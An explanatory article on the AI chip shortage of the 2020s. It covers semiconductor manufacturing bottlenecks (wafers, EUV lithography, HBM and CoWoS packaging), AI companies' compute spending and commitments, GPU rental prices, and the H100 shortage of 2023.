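# The AI chip shortage of the 2020s: demand, TSMC's capacity and the building of alternative chip factories

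## How an AI chip is made and what can run short

Since the AI chip shortage began in 2023, the companies that build and run AI models have wanted more accelerators than the chip industry can make. An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Accelerators supply most of the processing capacity, or compute, used to train and run modern AI models, so a limit on chip production also limits how much AI anyone can train or sell.

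In 2023 the shortage was in packaging, the step that joins the parts of an accelerator into one device. By 2026 most complaints were about silicon wafers and memory. The production chain explains how one shortage can turn into another.

### From design to server

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design their own accelerators but own no factories that could make them. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. For leading accelerators, that foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Design takes years, and TSMC's customers now start working with it at least two to three years ahead, according to company remarks published by the trade site SemiWiki. Because engineers design a chip to fit one foundry's process, a buyer who finds TSMC full would have to redo much of the physical design to move the chip to Samsung or Intel.

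TSMC makes the chip in a fab, a factory that processes wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm across. Machines lay down a thin film of material, print a pattern on it with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat. After hundreds of these steps, the wafer carries many copies of one circuit. A wafer of leading-edge chips typically takes three to four months to process. The fab then tests the circuits, and a saw cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies.

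Memory comes from other companies, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An accelerator can do arithmetic far faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers, so it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed right beside the processor. Many current products have stacks eight or twelve dies high. The dies are cut from wafers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. These wafers also need months of processing, and stacking the dies adds more time. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei listed HBM base dies, the control chips at the bottom of the stacks, among the products that use the company's 3 nm lines. Some HBM therefore depends on the same wafer supply as the accelerators it serves.

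Packaging joins the processor dies and HBM stacks. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets them side by side on a layer of very fine wiring, then mounts the whole on a base that connects to a circuit board. TSMC can pass some of this work to specialist assemblers such as ASE and Amkor, and Intel sells a rival method called EMIB. Packaging and final testing take weeks. In *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, the analyst Bajarin (2026) described a tour of Intel's packaging plant, where every tile needs its own assembly and testing, and called the automation problems immense.

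Server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta do the last stage, which takes several more weeks. In its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia described a Blackwell system that links 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one liquid-cooled design. Such a system also needs networking chips, optical parts, circuit boards and cooling equipment, all from other suppliers.

A trade dispute showed roughly how long the whole production chain takes. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had designed for China to fit American export rules. Nvidia cancelled its orders and released the production slots it had reserved at TSMC. By July the government had promised licences after all, but TSMC had given the lines to other work. The market-research firm TrendForce (2025) relayed reports that a restart could take up to nine months, even though the chip's design was finished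 and TSMC had already made it in volume. HotHardware's *TSMC Secures 300,000 H20 AI Chip Order* traced the nine-month figure to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

### Process nodes and EUV

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes have names like "3 nm", but nothing in particular on a 3 nm chip is 3 nm wide. TSMC's 3 nm node, N3, has several versions. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted about 25 layers in the original version that needed the most advanced kind of lithography, almost double the number in the previous 5 nm node, and early yields were poor. A later version, N3E, needs far fewer of these layers and costs less. Two 3 nm wafers can therefore take quite different amounts of machine time.

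This lithography uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, because finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. A tin plasma emits the light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, which helps explain why no other company sells them.

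EUV machines are also slow for their price. Before N3 went into production, SemiAnalysis estimated that each wafer would need 30 to 35 EUV exposures, and that a fab with ten machines at $150 million apiece could process only about 15,000 such wafers a month. Machines have since improved and N3 has become simpler, but each additional exposure still reduces the number of wafers a machine can process.

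EUV also limits the size of a die. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, a machine for 5 nm and 3 nm production, exposes a field of at most 26 mm by 33 mm, or 858 mm². AI chip designers want large dies because they hold more arithmetic units, and TechSpot noted in September 2026 that many AI processors are close to the largest size that manufacturers can economically make. When one die is not enough, designers join two, as Nvidia did with Blackwell. ASML's next generation of machines, High-NA EUV, prints finer detail over a smaller field, which is a drawback for designers of large AI chips. ASML plans to restore the lost area by using a larger mask, the plate that carries the pattern.

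### How many accelerators come from one wafer

Take a die at the full 858 mm². A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², so simple division gives 82 dies. That is too many, since rectangles do not fit neatly into a circle and the ones that hang over the edge are useless. A standard correction subtracts the wafer's circumference divided by the die's diagonal, here 42 mm:

whole dies ≈ wafer area ÷ die area − circumference ÷ diagonal

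≈ 70,686 ÷ 858 − 942 ÷ 42 ≈ 82.4 − 22.4 = 60

This is an approximation. De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared several such formulas with exact counts and worked out coefficients that bring the results close to those counts. An estimate of 60 dies per wafer is accurate enough here. If each accelerator uses two dies and every die works, one wafer yields 30 accelerators.

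Some dies on every wafer fail, because a stray particle or a badly printed line can ruin a circuit. Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. At a yield of 60%, a wafer with 60 dies gives 36 good ones, enough for 18 two-die accelerators if the dies are tested before packaging. If untested dies were paired at random, both would work only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). About 11 of the 30 accelerators would work, and the expensive HBM in the other 19 would be wasted.

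Big dies suffer more from the same dirt. The textbook supplement *Integrated Circuit Cost* gives a formula that its authors base on years of factory observations:

yield = 1 ÷ (1 + defects per unit area × die area ÷ 2)²

If 60% of 858 mm² dies work, the yield formula implies roughly one fatal defect for every 15 cm² of silicon. At the same defect rate, about 94% of 100 mm² dies, which are about the size of a phone processor, would work. Some 640 of these fit on the same wafer, so around 85% of its area ends up in working chips, compared with 44% for the larger dies. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula is old, its exponent varies with the process, and foundries keep their actual yields private. Designers also reduce the loss by including spare circuits, and can often sell a die with one dead block by switching that block off.

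Raising yield is the cheapest way to add capacity. In the example, going from 60% to 80% increases output from 18 accelerators per wafer to 24, a third more, without extra machines. Because yield starts low, wafer counts overstate how many working chips a new production line makes. Bajarin describes yields in the first two years of a node as poor and says the node barely breaks even.

Published estimates for real products are lower than the example. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, SemiAnalysis's Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated that moving a quarter of TSMC's 2026 smartphone wafers on N3, about 109,000, to accelerators would yield some 700,000 extra Nvidia Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million extra seventh-generation Google TPUs. That is between six and seven Rubins per wafer, or about 14 TPUs. Part of the difference is probably because the processors and network switches that go with Rubin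 also use N3 wafers.

### Why a new fab takes years

Wei gave the standard estimate on the April 2026 call that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to full output. He was answering an analyst's question about competitors, including Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk had recently announced, and said there were "no shortcuts" for them.

Most of the difficulty in building a fab is in the cleanroom, where the wafers are processed. Filters remove airborne particles that would ruin circuits, temperature and humidity have to stay almost constant, and the floor must not transmit vibration. The builders also need to provide ultrapure water plants, gas lines, chemical handling systems and a very large, steady supply of electricity. Crews can install the production machines only once all of this works. Engineers then adjust hundreds of interdependent steps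 and run test wafers, waiting months for each batch before they know what to correct. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab, for example, was complete by April 2026, but the company scheduled volume production for the second half of 2027.

Floor space has also become a limit. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC could not add N3 wafers in 2026 because it had nowhere to put the machines. Consistent with this, TSMC has been converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work, and it plans to close two old fabs that run 6-inch and 8-inch wafers and use the space to support leading-edge production. The machines are scarce too. Tom's Hardware noted in its report on the April call that equipment makers were also short of capacity.

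Bajarin estimates that a new fab costs roughly $30 billion and that a fab loses money when it runs below 75 to 80% of capacity. By Wei's timetable, a fab that TSMC starts in 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031, so whether it makes money will depend on demand at that time.

### The scarcest input sets the output

An accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging. None of these can substitute for another, so the one in shortest supply limits how many accelerators ship. If a month's supply includes wafers for 100 accelerators, HBM for 80 and packaging for 60, only 60 ship. Dies for another 40 go into storage, along with memory for 20 of them. Doubling the wafer supply would not increase shipments. Raising packaging capacity from 60 to 90 would increase them only to 80, because memory would then be the limit, so a successful investment in packaging can be followed by news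 reports of a memory shortage.

It is hard to tell from outside which input limits the supply of AI chips. In January 2026 Bajarin named CoWoS packaging as the binding constraint, with demand 15 to 20% above supply and no relief before 2028. In March Chiam and colleagues judged that packaging was easing and that N3 wafers were now the main limit. Bajarin's figures partly support this view. They include a wafer deficit of 20 to 25%, although that covers all of TSMC's customers and not just the makers of accelerators. By July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that both were tight and that excess orders were going to other foundries, assemblers and testing firms.

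The bottleneck is hard to identify because manufacturers have reason to match capacity across every stage of production. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans its CoWoS packaging capacity around its wafer supply, because packaging lines with nothing to package would be a waste. When each stage is planned this way, several run full at once, and a full stage looks much the same whether or not it is limiting output. An input is the bottleneck if more of it alone would raise shipments, which order books do not show.

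Shortages of small parts can also limit supply, because a missing circuit board can hold up an accelerator just as a missing die can. Broadcom, which works with Google on the TPU, wanted more TSMC wafers in December 2026, but EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* also listed optical components, printed circuit boards and packaging among the company's constraints.

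### What counts as a shortage, and why it can last

Economists define a shortage as a situation in which buyers want more of a good than sellers can supply at the price they charge. High prices alone do not make a shortage. In a simple market, a shortage should end on its own, because sellers raise the price until enough buyers drop out. If the price does not rise that far, the goods have to be allocated in some other way, such as by queue, quota or long-standing relationships.

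The chip market differs from a simple market partly because much of the supply is sold under contracts that fix price and volume well in advance. In 2026, for example, ordinary DRAM became so expensive that, according to Chiam and colleagues, its profit margins approached or even exceeded those on HBM at contracted prices. Memory makers then had little reason to switch more wafers to HBM, which uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. Accelerator companies would probably have had to offer more than the contract price to get more HBM made, and the next general round of price talks was for 2027.

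TSMC rations its wafers instead of auctioning them to the highest bidder. Its prices were high enough to give it a gross margin of 66% in early 2026, yet customers still could not get all the wafers they wanted. Wei insists that the company does not "play favorites", while Chiam and colleagues call it a kingmaker and see AI customers getting clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a foundry can treat rival accelerator designers evenly while still steering scarce wafers towards larger, more expensive chips. Charging whatever the market would bear during a shortage could damage customer trust, which Wei names among the fundamentals of the foundry business, and would give customers a strong reason to fund a competitor. Rationing also makes a place in the queue valuable, as Nvidia found when it gave up its slots for the H20.

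Higher prices eventually bring new supply, but fabs take three to five years to reach full output, so a shortage can last a long time. Fear of a glut slows the response further. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts future overcapacity among the risks of the present memory boom. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reported a warning from the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, that "even money can't buy goods". Team Group's chief expected the worst to last through mid-2027 and saw little chance for supply to match demand before late 2028, though a memory seller has an interest in customers believing this and ordering early.

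Early ordering makes the shortage harder to measure. A company that expects to receive half of what it asks for may ask for double, then drop the extra orders when supply improves. TSMC tries to guard against this by checking its customers' forecasts with the companies that buy from them, mainly the large cloud companies. This check is useful, but it isn't independent, because the cloud companies are competing for the same chips.

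## Demand for AI chips from training, research and everyday use

AI companies use computing power for research, final training runs and inference. During research, engineers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. The final training run then produces the model for release. Inference is running a finished model, either to answer questions or to power an agent, a system that carries out a long task in many steps.

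Final training runs use only a small part of the compute that AI companies pay for, though people often blame them for the chip shortage. The claim seems plausible because these runs are growing quickly. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts the growth at four to five times a year for the largest language models, but data on closed models are limited after early 2025.

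### How AI companies divide their compute

The most detailed estimate covers OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. It also estimated the cost of the final training runs for the released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, a run with 70,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $400 million.

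Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that all of OpenAI's final training runs made up 9.6% of that year's R&D compute spending. That is about $480 million, or 7% of the whole compute bill. The estimate is uncertain because the investor documents included a forecast for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess that OpenAI's accountants spread research costs over two years. A longer period would make the final runs' share even smaller.

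Denain and Wu also examined two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, that had published accounts before listing in Hong Kong. Final training runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, though the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Spending is still the better measure for a chip shortage, since nobody else can use a chip that sits idle between experiments.

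GPT-5 is further evidence against the claim. Epoch AI judged that the model's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Inference has grown at OpenAI too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. This excludes the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks including it would add around 25% to OpenAI's total and bring inference to about 60%.

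Newer figures from Anthropic suggest the opposite. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serve customers. Everyday use had therefore not overtaken research even at a developer whose sales were growing extremely fast. The two are also hard to separate, because in reinforcement learning a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so much of the computing consists of running the model.

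By a rough calculation, final training runs use only a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025. If they used half, with 60% of that going to R&D and 10% to 23% of the R&D compute going to final runs, then their final runs used about 3% to 7% of the world total. Much of the compute outside these labs runs recommendation systems for social media feeds and advertising, serves cloud customers, or supports smaller developers and models for images and biology.

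However, a shortage depends on how fast new demand arrives, so shares of existing compute are not enough to show who causes it. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI computing power only tripled in 2025. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes of the tight supply in early 2026. The leading developers seem to be responsible for much of the pressure on supply, though mostly through experiments and inference.

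This growth cannot continue for long without a much larger chip industry. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers held 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their own each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

### Spending by cloud companies and AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so other companies buy most of the chips. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers) rose by about 70% in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that they were forecasting similar growth for the year. At that rate, they would spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2024. The sharpest change was at Google. Chiam and colleagues noted in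 March that analysts had roughly doubled their forecasts of its 2026 spending.

Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure by all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of American GDP. For 2027 it used "perhaps $1 trillion" as a working figure and warned that rapid growth might not continue after 2026. The spending already took up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so they would need outside finance or much higher profits to keep increasing it by 70% a year.

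AI developers have promised to spend more than they currently earn. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. It internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, compared with 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Anthropic disclosed its compute commitments in an October filing as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, including contracts that last up to 20 years. The company had also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, and to pay $125.2 billion over five years for data centres that partners would build for its direct use. Downing counted about $800 billion of chip contracts in the same filing, so the total depends on which commitments are counted.

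Anthropic amended the filing in early November (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune, 2026). The new version listed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments (*Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, EconoTimes, 2026). That equals about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate, and it excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments.

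Adding these sums to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would count some chips twice. When Amazon buys accelerators and rents them to Anthropic, the same chips appear in both Amazon's spending and Anthropic's commitments. Some deals add no new chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's xAI had already built for itself, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

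### Agentic coding in early 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in spring 2026, attributes much of that year's sudden demand to agents that write software, above all Anthropic's Claude Code. A coding agent uses more inference than a chatbot answering a single question because it needs inference at every step as it reads files, writes a change, runs tests and tries again. One user can also have several agents working at once.

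Anthropic's annualised revenue, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. Chiam and colleagues counted $6 billion of new annualised revenue in February alone and thought Anthropic would have added more with more compute. SemiAnalysis also listed image and video generation and the use of open-weight models among the causes.

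SemiAnalysis, which sells research on this market and brokers some rentals, estimates that AI tools return five to ten times their cost. It concludes that rental prices could rise a long way before customers cut back. The estimate is the judgement of its own staff, who are heavy users of Claude Code, and may not hold for less enthusiastic companies. The revenue growth is better established, since Epoch AI reported annualised sales of $30 billion by the end of March and almost $45 billion by May.

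Limited supply also tightened the market. Memory prices had soared, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra memory cost them. Some cloud operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters, so less compute came online. If serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, based on the company's compute accounts, coding agents probably also raised demand for chips indirectly, by bringing in money that Anthropic could spend on research.

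### How to measure scarcity

The usual measure is the hourly price of renting one GPU, but the same chip has several prices at once. On-demand customers pay a posted rate and can leave at any time. Spot prices change with spare capacity. Most rentals by value are under contracts with privately negotiated prices. To find these prices, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and publishes a range for one-year H100 contracts. The market for one-year contracts is sensitive to shortages because it includes customers that could not get what they wanted elsewhere. AI labs mostly sign for four or five years and rent tens of thousands of GPUs at a time.

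Posted prices for on-demand GPUs lag behind demand because a cloud company may leave its rate unchanged for months while its machines fill up, then raise it in one jump. The share of machines in use is therefore a better indicator of demand than price.

The summer figure for the H100 comes from the technology site Digital Citizen, and the October figure comes from price lists that the consultancy IntuitionLabs checked.

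| Date | Price per H100-hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $2 | general cloud rate | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| about August 2026 | approaching $3 | reported rental rate | Digital Citizen |
| October 2026 | $3.99 | list price at Lambda and Runpod | IntuitionLabs |

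Most contract prices from the 2023 shortage stayed private, but SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts in 2026 at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier, so those chips had lost none of their rental value.

The main turning point was October 2025. Demand for H100s held up, although most people in the market had expected rents to keep falling because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. The one-year price passed $2 in late January 2026, and by March it was nearly 40% above its low. List prices rose later. Between August and October, Runpod raised its H100 rate from $3.29 to $3.99, and Amazon raised its rate for prepaid blocks of time from $5.19 to $5.97. The last row of the table is therefore not directly comparable with the contract prices above it, but each series was rising.

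Prices changed more for newer chips. The investor Tunguz reported that the spot price of a B200, a Blackwell GPU, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median on-demand price of the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Several chips in that group were not yet on sale in 2024, so part of the rise comes from a change in the products. The median price of GPUs released between 2020 and 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and that of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06 despite the shortage.

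Prices also don't reflect demand from customers who cannot rent GPUs at any price. Waiting times, the most visible sign of the 2023 shortage, reflect some of it. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis reported waits until June or July for new Blackwell clusters. Half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for a customer who wanted only 64 GPUs. Advance sales show how long such a shortage will last, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. *Nvidia grappling with internal compute needs amid GPU shortages* (Liang, 2026) reported that by July Nvidia itself was short of GPUs for internal use.

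### Whether the demand is real

Sceptics have two main reasons to think that chip orders overstate demand. One is that buyers who expect rationing may place duplicate orders. Some behaviour in the rental market in early 2026 fits this pattern. Cloud companies bought hardware early to avoid the next price rise, and this pushed prices up further. Customers renting GPUs on demand refused to give them back, and some sublet parts of their clusters.

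The other reason is circular financing. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer promises to spend the same amount renting the cloud company's compute. The cloud company orders accelerators to meet the contract, so TSMC receives real orders even though no user has yet paid for anything. If investors lose confidence, the developer may be unable to keep its promise.

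Anthropic's finances have some of these features. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute, own stakes in it and buy its products. Forlini also listed potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. OpenAI depends on investors even more. Leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion and its costs at $34 billion. It paid close to half of that $34 billion to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders.

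Customers do pay for much of the compute, however. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, although Nolan reported slower growth and a return to an operating loss. The $77 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, Google and Amazon is less than a tenth of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments. Circular deals therefore cannot account for most of what the company has promised to buy, and it must find most of the money elsewhere.

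Rising GPU rents are evidence against simple hoarding, because a company with more GPUs than it can use has a strong incentive to rent out the extra ones at 2026 prices. They are weaker evidence about circular financing, because a developer's spending pushes up rents just as much whether the money comes from investors or customers.

TSMC has the most to lose if the orders are false, since it must pay for fabs years before they produce anything. *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 Stratechery commentary, quotes C.C. Wei as saying he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. He had spent three or four months checking orders with customers and cloud companies, and had looked into power supplies, turbines, server racks and cooling. The cloud companies told him that they had planned their electricity five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck.

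TSMC repeated this defence on 15 October, during a sharp fall in Asian chip shares. Investors were worried about higher interest rates, the returns on AI spending and calls to slow AI development. According to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, TSMC said it makes its own estimate of demand from the cloud companies' capital expenditure, data-centre construction, finances and access to power. It had sent a team to the United States to inspect progress on power and data centres. By this estimate demand still exceeded supply, and TSMC expected the gap to widen in 2027.

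Site inspections are a good way to detect double ordering, because accelerators need buildings and electricity, which duplicate orders don't have. They are also more independent than asking customers how much they want. TSMC has an interest in calming investors, but it would bear much of the cost if it believed its customers too easily, and it had been slow to expand after the AI boom began.

Its financial checks leave a larger gap because, according to 박, they cover the cloud companies, while the riskiest commitments come from the AI developers that rent from those companies. A cloud company can look financially healthy today partly because OpenAI or Anthropic has signed a long contract with it. Demand for the fabs that TSMC starts in 2026 will therefore depend on what those developers can afford around the end of the decade.

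## The Nvidia H100 shortage of 2023 and the packaging bottleneck

GPUs had also been scarce from 2020 to 2022, for reasons that had little to do with AI. People stuck at home during the pandemic bought gaming hardware while many kinds of chips and components were running short. PCWorld also blamed expensive shipping, new American tariffs and resellers who used bots to empty online shops. AMD had to divide its supply of TSMC's 7 nm wafers among graphics chips, PC processors and the chips it designed for two new games consoles. Then the price of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people could mine with ordinary graphics cards, rose from $350 in October 2020 to almost $2,000 the following February. TechRadar's *Can't buy a new GPU?* (2021) cited an estimate by Jon Peddie Research that miners and scalpers bought a quarter of the GPUs sold in early 2021.

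By 2023 demand for phones and PCs had weakened, and TSMC expected its revenue to fall by about 10% that year. Much of the chip industry therefore had spare capacity when the shortage of Nvidia's H100 accelerator began.

### The rush for H100s

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, soon after Nvidia began selling the H100. Companies that wanted to train or run large language models mostly wanted the H100. Pascal (2023), in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, put its speed at about 2.3 times that of its predecessor, the A100, for training and 3.5 times for inference. OpenAI postponed features because it had too few GPUs.

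Pascal estimated that the main buyers might want about 432,000 H100s, worth some $15 billion. The list included 50,000 for OpenAI, 30,000 for each big cloud company and 10,000 each for smaller developers such as Anthropic. Pascal called the numbers guesses, left out Chinese companies, and warned that some chips were counted twice, once for the cloud company and once for its customer. Nvidia planned to ship 550,000 H100s in 2023, according to a Financial Times report cited in AIwire's *Nvidia H100* (2023). If both figures are roughly right, a full year's output could have covered the list. But buyers wanted their chips at once, and Nvidia expected much more supply in the second half of the year than in the first.

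Reported waiting times differ because they measure different things. Makers of H100 servers commonly quoted 36 to 52 weeks, according to T0@st in *NVIDIA AI GPU Customers Reportedly Selling Off Excess Hardware*. An investor said in Deccan Herald's *The desperate hunt for AI boom's most indispensable prize* that start-ups could wait up to nine months to rent from a cloud company. Pascal expected a start-up ordering 5,000 GPUs to get most of them in four to five months and the rest after about six.

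Nvidia decided who got H100s first. It raised prices somewhat, but not enough to clear the queue, and gave each cloud company an allocation. Pascal's contacts in the industry said that Nvidia wanted to know who would end up using the chips. A cloud company could get extra H100s by bringing in a customer that Nvidia liked, and committing more money up front also helped. CoreWeave, a young cloud company in which Nvidia had invested, was the first to offer H100s. By Pascal's estimates, it had booked 35,000 to 40,000 of them, while Google's cloud had about 25,000. Google and Amazon design accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, and some people in the industry suspected that Nvidia held this against them, though Pascal labelled that idea speculation. Google and Amazon had also been slower to adopt the networking that many start-ups wanted, which could partly explain the difference in demand for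 their clouds.

The shortage hit small companies hardest. Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia executive, played it down by pointing out that cloud companies had already sold much of their H100 capacity in advance. This left start-ups that needed thousands of chips with few options, according to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*. One founder complained in The Business Standard's *AI chip crunch* that big companies were stockpiling. Calcalistech reported that some start-ups applied for government grants that came with access to chips, or reworked their software to need less computing. Index Ventures, an investment firm, arranged for Oracle to supply H100s and A100s to its youngest portfolio companies at no cost to them.

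Universities faced competition too, because many academic researchers share supercomputers that use the same kind of accelerator. AIwire noted that high-performance computing centres were trying to buy H100s alongside the AI companies. Governments with money could still get some, with Saudi Arabia buying at least 3,000 H100s and the United Arab Emirates buying thousands of Nvidia chips. The Saudi purchase was under 1% of the planned output for 2023, but a few thousand chips were enough for a national project, since the Emirates had trained their Falcon language model on only 384 A100s.

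By February 2024 the wait for an H100 had fallen to three or four months. Some companies cut their orders or resold chips they were not using, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*, although developers of large models were still short of them. The resales suggest that part of the demand in 2023 came from fear of the shortage. A cloud executive told Pascal that year that scarcity made GPUs look like a competitive advantage, so companies hoarded them and made the scarcity worse.

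### Why packaging was the limit

On TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), C.C. Wei said the company had no problem supplying the wafers but could not fill all its orders for CoWoS packaging. He expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024. In September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80% of customers' CoWoS needs, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Prediction* (2023). He said demand had tripled within a year.

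Nvidia's orders support this explanation, because a company would be unlikely to stockpile processors if they were the scarce part. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) found that TSMC's 5 nm lines, which also made the H100, were less than 70% full. Nvidia used the spare capacity to make processors well before it needed them, and TSMC stored the nearly finished wafers until it had room to package them.

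TSMC's wafer lines had spare capacity because phone and PC makers had cut their orders. AI processors brought in only about 6% of TSMC's revenue, so the lines could handle even a large jump in AI demand. CoWoS packaging had few other customers whose orders could fall and free up capacity. Patel and colleagues estimated that AI was already using most of the world's CoWoS and HBM, and had taken up all the spare capacity by the first quarter of 2023. HBM supply was also tight, with SK Hynix making over 95% of the generation that most H100s used.

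An H100 package holds one 814 mm² processor with six positions for HBM around it. The most common version has five working stacks and a blank piece of silicon in the sixth position for support. Beneath them is the interposer, a layer of silicon with fine wiring and vertical connections through it, which TSMC makes on a wafer. The interposer has to be much larger than the processor, which almost fills the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC therefore prints the interposer in several adjoining exposures, and the wiring has to line up where they meet.

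TSMC then places the processors and memory stacks precisely on the interposer wafer and bonds them through tiny solder bumps. The finished interposer is about 0.1 mm thick and can crack or peel. After cutting the wafer, TSMC or a partner mounts each piece on its base. Testing matters at every stage because one bad joint can ruin a good processor and all the memory beside it.

None of this requires EUV machines. Shang-yi Chiang, who led TSMC's research when it developed CoWoS, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) that the interposer worked well with silicon technology three generations old. TSMC had little CoWoS capacity in 2023 mainly because hardly anyone had wanted it before.

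Chiang proposed the idea after returning to TSMC in 2009. On a graphics card, the wide wiring of the circuit board kept the memory far from the GPU, and a simulation showed a resulting loss of about 30% in speed and 60% in power. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, gave the project 400 engineers and $100 million. Nvidia, the obvious customer, turned it down. By Chiang's account, Nvidia's head of outsourcing objected that TSMC wanted a 30% margin, while ordinary packaging companies accepted 5% and were more flexible about holding stock. A new technology was also a serious risk for any customer. The only buyer was Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips, which ordered 50 wafers a month, and Chiang became "a joke in the company".

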